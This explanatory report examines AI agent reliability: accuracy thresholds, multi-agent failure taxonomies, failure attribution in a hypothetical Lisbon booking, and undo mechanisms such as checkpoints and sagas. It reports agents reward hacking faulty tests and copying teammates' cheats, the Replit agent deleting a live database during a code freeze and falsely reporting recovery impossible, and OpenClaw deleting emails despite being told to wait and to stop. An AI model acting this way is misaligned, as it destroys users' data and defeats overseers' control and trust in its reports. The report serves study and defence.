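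A more serious gap for this subject is that the study tests only single agents and leaves teams to future research. Kelly and colleagues' results do hint at how well one agent can check another. When several models failed on a family of questions, they tended to fail on the same variant. In one case, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same variant. Using an agent from another company as a checker may therefore do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope.

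Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor scored 73.7%. Neither model was in the panel that selected the questions. This is a large gain in consistency between versions, so Princeton's "small gains" may not apply to the models of December 2026. It doesn't refute the Princeton finding, because answering a question about a picture is much simpler than handling a refund over many steps.

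Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as the grocery agents do. Some would say that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, but the researchers accept this only for an agent that is never wrong.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

None of these sources proposes a threshold for consumer services. The Princeton study recommends that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they release an agent, but gives no numbers. It calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for work that nobody reviews. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to a threshold in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study. They think that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable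 failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, and expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

Other industries have much stricter targets. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For the highest grade of an international standard for industrial safety systems, Rabanser and colleagues cite a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. These targets don't transfer directly to a shopping agent. One reason is that a wrong grocery order doesn't kill anyone. Another is that such targets depend on defining what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will operate in. Nobody can do that for an agent that accepts any request. A provider could do it for a single type of errand, such as price-match claims, so it makes more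 sense to set a threshold for each type of errand than for the whole product.

The right level of reliability also looks different to a customer than to a provider. Someone who makes one purchase a week through an agent would see about five failures a year at 90% accuracy, and one in 19 years at 99.9%. Most people would be content with the lower failure rate. But a service that handled a million purchases a week at 99.9% would get 1,000 wrong every week. If each purchase cost $200, which is roughly the Muse average, customers, shops and banks would have $200,000 in purchases to dispute each week.

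An agent does not need to be as reliable when users confirm its actions. If users catch four in five errors before approving a purchase, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time leaves one uncaught error per 1,000 purchases. An agent that buys without asking must be right 99.9% of the time to match that. This is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' recommendation that reliability requirements rise with autonomy.

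A provider that claimed to meet such a threshold would need far more evidence than current benchmarks provide. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures, or about 300,000 for less than once in 100,000. Five runs of 26 airline tasks provide only 130 attempts. A company whose agents file thousands of refund claims a week could collect the evidence from its own records if it finds out which claims went wrong.

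## Failures between agents and the search for their cause

The Princeton and Google tests measured one agent or model at a time, so they can't detect failures that arise between agents, such as the lost arrival date in the Lisbon booking. After such a failure, the user has a wrong result and, at best, a long record of messages that may not show the cause.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

The best-known catalogue of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to label 1,642 execution records from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams. These include ChatDev, whose agents take the roles of staff at a software company, and Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general assistant in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and read files.

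Experts first read about 150 records and grouped the problems they found, without a ready-made list. Three of them then labelled the same records independently and revised the definitions until their agreement score reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A language model, which matched the experts' labels 94% of the time in a trial, then labelled the full collection.

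| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
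| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one example of a design failure, ChatDev's agents received a request for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but delivered one that needs the coordinates of the squares. Verification also failed in ChatDev's chess programs, because the reviewing agent checked that the code compiled but didn't run it or compare it with the rules of chess.

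In the clearest example of misalignment, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried the email address anyway. The login failed, though one more message between the agents would have been enough to get it right.

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the teams without changing the underlying model. ChatDev originally completed 25% of a set of small programming projects. Clearer roles, with senior agents making the final decisions, raised this to 34.4%. A new workflow, which sent work back for revision until a reviewing agent approved it, raised it to 40.6%. A team that solves maths problems went from about 85% to 90% with a better prompt. A provider can therefore fix some failures without a better model, but ChatDev still failed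 on most of the projects.

These shares come from older models and open-source frameworks. The researchers left out closed commercial products because they couldn't get the records. The most common failures also aren't always the most harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification was a much stronger sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. A user therefore has little reason to worry when an agent searches for the same hotel twice, but more when a check approves something false.

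MAST also assumes that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private records. This arrangement removes some failures, because agents that never shared a conversation can't lose its history, but it introduces others. For example, one agent may never discover what another can do, so a parent's agent might pay to reserve a room that the hotel's agent could have held for free.

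### How the structure of a team affects errors

A provider can connect the same agents in several ways. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, giving each structure the same tools and a matched computing budget. The fourth column of the table below shows each kind of team's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

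| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Error amplification in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Apart, with outputs simply joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | By debating with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Under an orchestrator that checks their work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
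| Hybrid | Under an orchestrator, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra computing work arises from coordination failures, so it doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the average success rates in the table imply a smaller increase. Both measures suggest that agents do worst when they work separately with no check.

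Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, a centralised team completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because separate agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent completed 56.8% and the four kinds of team between 17% and 35%. The teams used much of their budget on messages about work that one agent could do in three steps. Planning a family trip involves both kinds of work. Several agents can compare hotels in different districts at once, but the hotel dates depend on the flight, so giving those two jobs to different agents risks losing the arrival date.

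An orchestrator helps with that kind of loss. In Kim and colleagues' records, a single agent failed to use an earlier established fact in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for a centralised team. But an orchestrator can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models false information in a team much as epidemiologists model infection. In the simplest form of the model, an error spreads when *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the rate at which it passes along each link between agents, *δ* is the rate at which agents recover from it, and *ρ* measures how densely the team is connected. For an orchestrator with four workers, *ρ* is 2. If agents drop a false belief 30% of the time in each round, the error spreads when it passes along each link more than 15% of the time.

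In that study's experiments, errors spread quickly through teams built around a hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. This seems to contradict the Google-led study, but the two findings could both hold if a hub's effect depends on whether it checks what it receives. An orchestrator that receives a false date can either reject it, which protects the other agents, or pass it on to all of them.

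### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

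Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers whether agents copy a cheat because its label acts as permission or because the record shows them a method that works. To find out, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". A provider that wants to stop cheating from spreading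 should therefore also remove rejected work from what other agents read.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the work carried an "accepted" label. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only written notes lowered the rate to 39%. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents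 cheated too, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning.

These results may not carry over to consumer services. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a similar situation could arise in a travel service. If the service's automatic check accepts any booking marked "confirmed", an agent might learn from a teammate's record to write "confirmed" without waiting for the hotel's reference number.

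### A room that didn't exist

Suppose the parent planning the week in Lisbon asks for a family room, and three agents from one provider handle the request.

1. The search agent opens a hotel's website, but the availability calendar doesn't load. It reports a free room at $180 a night anyway.
2. The verifier compares the dates and price with the parent's request, finds that they match, and approves the room.
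3. The orchestrator books it through a reseller that takes payment at once and checks with the hotel afterwards.

The hotel is full. The reseller refunds the room but keeps a $90 fee. Which agent caused the loss?

Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from the record of a failed run, which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. A mistaken action by agent *i* at step *t* of a failed run *τ* is a decisive error if the run would succeed with a correct action in its place, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusting to the correction. In symbols, *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and (*i*, *t*) is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0, where *τ*⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the corrected run. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest marks the decisive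 step, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

All three mistakes in the hotel case are decisive. An honest search report would have led the team to another hotel. If the verifier had opened the hotel's own page, it would have rejected the room, and if the orchestrator had asked the hotel first, it wouldn't have paid. The search agent's mistake came first, so under this rule it is the responsible agent.

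*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule in its benchmark, TraceElephant, which looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the team can still recover until that agent misses it. In one example, almost the same as the hotel case, an agent invents a fact, a verifier fails to catch it, and the blame goes to the verifier.

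Even under this rule, the cause depends on how the provider designed the team. If the orchestrator books whatever the verifier approves, the approval makes the failure inevitable. If the orchestrator must also get the hotel's confirmation before it pays, the team can still recover after the verifier's mistake, so by the same rule the orchestrator is the cause.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, MP-Bench, which allows more than one right answer about what caused a failure. Three hired experts independently examined 289 execution records. They marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the hotel case, one expert might blame the invented room, while another might expect search results to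 contain errors and blame the decision to pay before confirming.

| Rule | Agent it blames | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction would have saved the task | Search agent | Report a failed page instead of guessing |
| Point at which the team misses its chance to recover | Verifier, if the orchestrator always follows its advice | Check the hotel's own page |
| Every step that experts can reasonably fault | Possibly all three | Make both repairs and confirm before paying |

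The last row is probably the most useful to an engineer, because any one of the repairs would have prevented this loss and all of them together would guard against more losses. It helps much less if the goal is to name a single culprit.

How much experts disagree also depends on their instructions. The MP-Bench experts received no guidance about what counts as a correct strategy. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a stricter definition, and the annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the definition used, and a provider can reduce it by stating each agent's job in advance.

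### How well the automatic methods work

Finding the cause of a failure by hand is slow. Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. Showing the model the whole record at once worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time worked best for identifying the step, with 14.2% accuracy. In the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all the methods had close to zero accuracy at identifying the step.

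Researchers have since tried replaying runs with one action changed, planting faults to create training examples, and comparing many runs statistically, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that a newer method, AgentLocate, did better on part of Who&When. Chen and colleagues instead kept fuller records, because Who&When includes each agent's output but not its input. They judged that the missing inputs made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When cases.

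| Test | What the method could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results (2025) | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentLocate, on automatically built teams in Who&When (2026) | Agents' outputs | 52–69% | 23–38% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Full record and partial replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

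The first two rows use different failures from the last three, so the comparison within TraceElephant is the most reliable. In that comparison, the full record nearly doubled accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure. Rerunning a few steps with a suspected mistake corrected helped only a little more. Even with both the full record and reruns, the method identified the wrong agent in a third of cases and the wrong step in two thirds. These figures also depend on giving the method the right answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

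Some of these results are less reliable than they look. Chen and colleagues wanted to test four other published methods, but none had runnable code, and the versions they rebuilt didn't match the reported accuracy. Their main tests also used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so current models may do better. According to In and colleagues, the low scores come mostly from grading against a single answer. When they sampled several answers from recent models, the answers closely matched the experts' various explanations. If they are right, models can already suggest good repairs, but a list of plausible causes still doesn't show which one a company should accept in a dispute.

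Attribution works better across many failures than for a single one. In Who&When, all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. The same methods are therefore much more useful to a provider deciding which agent to fix after thousands of failed bookings than to a parent trying to find out why one booking failed.

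### What the parent needs for a complaint

If the provider's log records only that the search agent reported a room, the verifier approved it, and the orchestrator booked it, several explanations are possible. The search agent may have invented the room, or the hotel's website may have wrongly shown one as free. The verifier may have ignored the failed calendar, or it may have received only the search agent's summary, which didn't mention it.

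To tell these explanations apart, the provider needs to record what each agent received as well as what it produced. TraceElephant's records are a good model. They include the original request, each agent's instructions and tools, the full input at every step, and the details and result of each tool call. For a booking, the provider should also save the web page as it loaded, the time, and the exact approval screen that the user saw. It has to do this for every run, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. The Lisbon booking would look like a success until the reseller heard from the hotel.

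Even when one provider holds the whole record, the parent usually sees much less of it, perhaps a list of steps like the one in the dots Activity view. The parent then has to rely on the provider to look for evidence against itself.

If the reseller and the hotel use their own agents, nobody has the whole record. The provider can show what its agents sent and received. The reseller knows why its system took payment before checking, and the hotel knows when its last family room sold. Each company sees only the outputs of the other companies' systems, a limit that made attribution much less accurate in Chen and colleagues' tests. The provider also can't replay the booking properly, because it can't return another company's system to its state that day.

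Sharing complete logs could expose private information. Chen and colleagues warn that records with full inputs may contain it, and they avoided the problem by using public test tasks and browsers without personal profiles. A real booking record could include the children's names, the family's travel dates and other emails the agent had read. Companies could limit the exposure by exchanging only the messages that passed between them, with times and a shared booking number. If they still disagreed, they could show the rest to an independent investigator. A signed record of what the parent authorised would help show whether the payment was within the instructions, but it wouldn't explain why the search agent reported a room.

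Even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't determine who should pay the $90. All three agents belong to the provider, so the parent has the same claim against it whether the search agent or the verifier made the decisive error. The diagnosis matters more in a dispute between the companies, but the reseller also chose to charge for a room it hadn't confirmed. The reseller's terms may allow it to keep the fee, and the law may divide the loss between the suppliers in some other way.

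An investigation may also cost more than the loss. If an expert needed 27 minutes to find the cause, the average for a Who&When failure, the provider could easily spend as much on the investigation as on refunding the fee. The provider would often do better to pay the parent promptly and study the failure later with similar ones. For the parent, the most useful evidence is the reseller's receipt and the hotel's message that it had no room, because they prove the loss even if nobody knows which agent caused it.

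## Two deletion incidents and the ways to undo an agent's actions

A provider can repay a lost $90 booking fee. If an agent deletes a user's emails or business records, the user needs the data back, and recovering it depends on what the service saved beforehand. In two well-known incidents, agents deleted data after their users had told them to change nothing.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders. Replit's AI agent writes and runs code based on users' descriptions in ordinary language. This was a business project, but Lemkin worked without a developer and depended on Replit's safeguards, much as a consumer would.

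Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent shouldn't change anything. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, it did so after its database queries returned no results. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin also accused the agent of making up reports and user data to hide the loss.

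The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had permission to delete the database, so nothing stopped it when it ignored the freeze. The app's test and live versions also shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so a command that might have been harmless on test data destroyed real records.

The agent then wrongly reported that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback was impossible. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. According to the engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Lemkin confirmed the next day that the rollback had been possible ("But we could"), in a post quoted by 80 Level's *AI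 coding tool deletes months of work for developer*.

A user who believed the agent's statement about the rollback might have given up on recovering the data. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust, because a language model can write a plausible account of its mistake without any record of what caused it.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, with the agent restricted to the test database by default. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, made restoring easier, and began adding a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze.

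The separation also changed recovery. In 2025, the rollback probably reached the live data because everything was in one database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback now leaves the live database unchanged, and the owner restores it separately, to any second in the past seven days by default. Suppose an agent damages a small shop's order records at 2 p.m. and the owner notices at 5 p.m. Restoring the database to 1:59 p.m. brings back the old orders but removes any placed since then. The owner can't return to a later point after the restore, so they should copy the new orders first.

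### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and connect to their accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running it on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to look at one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to."

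The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced Yue's posts, describes a screenshot in which the agent sets out to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue sent it a question at 6:00 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. Unable to stop it from a phone, Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

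Yue believes the instruction to wait was lost in a process called compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue's main inbox was large enough to trigger this. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but if that inbox never triggered compaction, those weeks gave no evidence about how the agent would behave on a large one.

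The explanation is plausible but unproven. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, cautions that the product's documentation doesn't independently confirm it. Yue had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files before the incident, and wondered afterwards whether some had survived, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, which were new. That would happen if the agent read its messages only after finishing a run of commands, but nobody has established that it did.

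Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later admitted it had broken the instruction and apologised. Yue did not say in the posts whether the emails were recovered or whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything in response. Yue could probably have recovered the emails, because the agent's commands moved them to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while.

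Both users told the agent not to take an action but left it able to do so. If Yue had given the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it, the email service would have enforced the restriction, and compaction couldn't have removed it.

### Stopping an agent and its helpers

A message asking an agent to stop works only if the model reads it and obeys. A dependable stop button has to work outside the model, and in a multi-agent system it has to reach more than one agent:

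1. The software that connects the agents to their tools refuses all new actions.
2. It shuts down every helper agent and every script they have started. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot was meant to keep looping until the old mail was gone, and a loop like that can outlive the agent that wrote it.
3. The user or provider withdraws the agents' access to outside accounts, in case a helper has escaped the shutdown.
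4. The provider asks each outside service which requests it has already accepted, because a payment sent a second before the stop may still go through.

Undoing an agent's actions is easier if only one agent at a time can change anything. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems under this rule. The agents that detect and diagnose faults have read-only access. A third agent makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The repair agent can run no more than 20 commands before the system checks the result, which limits the damage it can do before anyone intervenes.

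Stopping an agent prevents further harm but can leave a job half done. If Yue's agent had been moving emails between accounts, a stop at the wrong moment could have left some in both accounts and others in neither.

### Holding an action until someone has checked it

The safest time to reverse an action is before it takes effect. Many email services offer an "undo send" button by waiting a few seconds before sending a message. OpenAI's dots hold purchases until the user approves them.

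In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early proposal to build undo into agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code for it beforehand. Judging afterwards is only sensible if the person can reject the result, so their system, GoEx, combines undo with limits on the damage an agent can do.

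GoEx can make an agent's change to a database provisionally and show the user the outcome. If the user agrees, GoEx commits the change, which makes it permanent. Otherwise the database discards it. Other people may have to wait while the change is pending. GoEx can instead commit the change immediately and have a language model write a second command to reverse it. GoEx tests both commands on a small imitation of the database. Committing immediately avoids the wait, but the reversal may still fail on the real data.

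GoEx has less control over an email account, so Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of each message before the agent deletes it. With those copies, Yue could have recovered the messages even if the agent had emptied the trash. Patil and colleagues describe a design and some working software but give no success rates.

A service that held every action would exhaust its users, so it needs a way to identify the actions that are hard to reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of how recoverable their effects are. Most of the tools only read information, but of the 203 that change something, 115 fell into the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less recoverable class. Some of the disagreement was about whether other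 people might see a change before anyone reversed it.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have asked for approval. The rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler policy of asking before anything that changes data would have paused it in 18 of them. Both policies would have interrupted ordinary runs an average of about 1.6 times per run. The extra protection came entirely from treating web pages as a route by which private data could leak. The replays involved no users, so they don't show how many of the attacks a person would have approved anyway.

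*POLAR* (2026) works out how to reverse an action before the agent runs it, and automatically rejects the action if its reversibility score is too low. The provider can therefore inspect the recovery plan in advance, whereas with many earlier systems people could examine a rollback only after it had happened.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can return. STRATUS saves one before each attempted repair. It also scores the severity of the system's condition using a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the score is no higher after the repair than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. If a repair raises the score from 15 to 30, the undo agent reverses the repair's commands, starting with the latest, until the score returns to 15.

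This works only if every command can be undone, so STRATUS rejects or replaces any that can't. When the repair agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup instead.

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o. STRATUS solved two problems with a single attempt at each, three when it could retry from whatever state the failed attempt had left, and nine when it could undo the failed attempt before retrying. The test was small and the model is old, but undo made a large difference because failed repairs had made the systems harder to fix.

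A consumer service would struggle to copy the severity score, because an inbox doesn't raise an alert when 200 wanted emails disappear, as a cloud system does when a server fails. The decision to undo the agent's actions would often depend on a person noticing the problem.

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always return an agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint, but it can reverse only some of the agent's actions in the outside world. If an agent pays for a hotel and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the payment, it may pay again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can request a rollback itself and keeps a written lesson afterward. For a shopping agent, the record that survives a rollback should include every payment already made.

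Restoring a checkpoint can erase other people's work too. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole file to undo an agent's edit also removed a later edit by someone else. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but could not resolve the conflict when both edits changed the same text.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

If a family changes its plans after its agent has booked a hotel room, the agent has to cancel the room, because the hotel can't restore its whole booking system to an earlier state for one family. The cancellation is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one.

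In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise such actions. In their "saga" pattern, a long job consists of steps *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, and each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *j* fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁ and works back to *C*₁. The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent moves money from a savings account into a current account and then pays a hotel. To undo both steps, it needs the hotel's refund before it can move the money back.

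*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to teams of agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with separate agents for flights, hotels and trains. Each booking has a matching cancellation. The system stores booking references, cancellation deadlines and dependencies outside the agents' memories, so an agent can still cancel a room after the original conversation has dropped out of its context.

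They ran four planning scenarios and give no success rates, but one failure shows why the outside record is useful. An agent that loses track of what has already happened can't identify what it needs to compensate for. In a wedding scenario, a traffic accident forced a change of plan at 1:00 p.m. The model DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport, although under the original plan that driver had arrived there at 12:40.

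### A trip with three bookings

Suppose the parent is now planning the Lisbon trip around a football match, and wants to go only if the flights, hotel and match tickets are all available. The flights cost $1,600 and are fully refundable. The hotel costs $1,200, with a $120 cancellation fee. The match tickets cost $240 and are non-refundable. If any booking fails, the service cancels the ones it has already made.

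| Booking order | Loss if flights fail | Loss if hotel fails | Loss if tickets fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets, hotel, flights | $360 | $240 | $0 |
| Flights, hotel, tickets | $0 | $0 | $120 |

Buying the tickets last cuts the largest possible loss from $360 to $120. If each booking independently has a 5% chance of failing, it cuts the average loss per attempted trip from about $28 to about $5.

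The best order also depends on how likely each booking is to fail. Let *c* be the cost of cancelling a booking and *p* the chance that it fails. Making booking 1 before booking 2 wastes *c*₁ if the first succeeds and the second fails, so the expected waste is *c*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. The opposite order has an expected waste of *c*₂(1 − *p*₂)*p*₁. To minimize the expected waste, the service should make the bookings in increasing order of *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. When the failure rates are equal, the booking that is most expensive to cancel goes last.

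Suppose the match is popular and the tickets have a 60% chance of selling out before the agent can buy them. Their score falls to 160, while the hotel's is 2,280, so the agent should buy the tickets before it books the hotel. The average loss is then about $5, compared with about $65 if it buys the tickets last. An agent should usually leave an irreversible purchase until last, but not when the item is scarce and the whole trip depends on it.

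An agent can often check all three before it buys anything, or ask the ticket seller to hold the seats for a few minutes. Either step makes it less likely that one booking fails after the others have gone through.

If the parent notices that the hotel dates are wrong only after the agent has bought everything, cancelling the whole trip costs $360 regardless of the booking order. If the service shows the parent the flight and hotel dates before it buys the tickets, the parent can still back out for $120. But a hotel might charge the full $1,200 for a cancellation in the last week, which is why SagaLLM records deadlines as well as fees.

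### When a confirmation goes missing

The calculation assumes that the agent knows which bookings succeeded. Suppose the hotel accepts the booking but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. An agent that tries again may reserve a second room for another $1,200.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this kind of failure on 12 simulated business tasks, including subscription renewals and wire transfers. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of the runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing and the agents simply retried, they recovered in only 21.5% of the cases they could otherwise complete. They carried out the same action twice in 58.4% of all runs with a missing confirmation.

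The best remedy is a unique reference number on each request. If a second request arrives with the same number, the shop's server doesn't charge again. This raised recovery to 97.2% when every server supported it, but only to 33.2% when some didn't. An AI provider can't solve the problem alone, because shops and hotels have to support the numbers too.

The alternative is for the agent to check whether the first request worked before it tries again. Sah and colleagues compared the two approaches on four of the tasks, with the connection failing at different moments:

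| When the failure happened | Recovery by simply retrying | Recovery by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action began | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the action | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the action, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Checking helped most when the action was complete and only the confirmation was missing. When the failure left the work half finished, checking saved only one of the four tasks, because in the others the agent either couldn't see the partial changes or couldn't repair them. The researchers added this method after their main comparison and didn't test failures during a cancellation. If the hotel doesn't reply to a cancellation, the agent should therefore check that the booking is gone before it reports a refund.

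### What undo can't reach

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the user can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A good backup can meet the first condition and sometimes the second, but not the third.

Messages are the clearest case of an action that can't be fully undone. An agent that has given away its user's address, as Muse did, can delete the message or send an apology, but it can't make a recipient who has read the address forget it.

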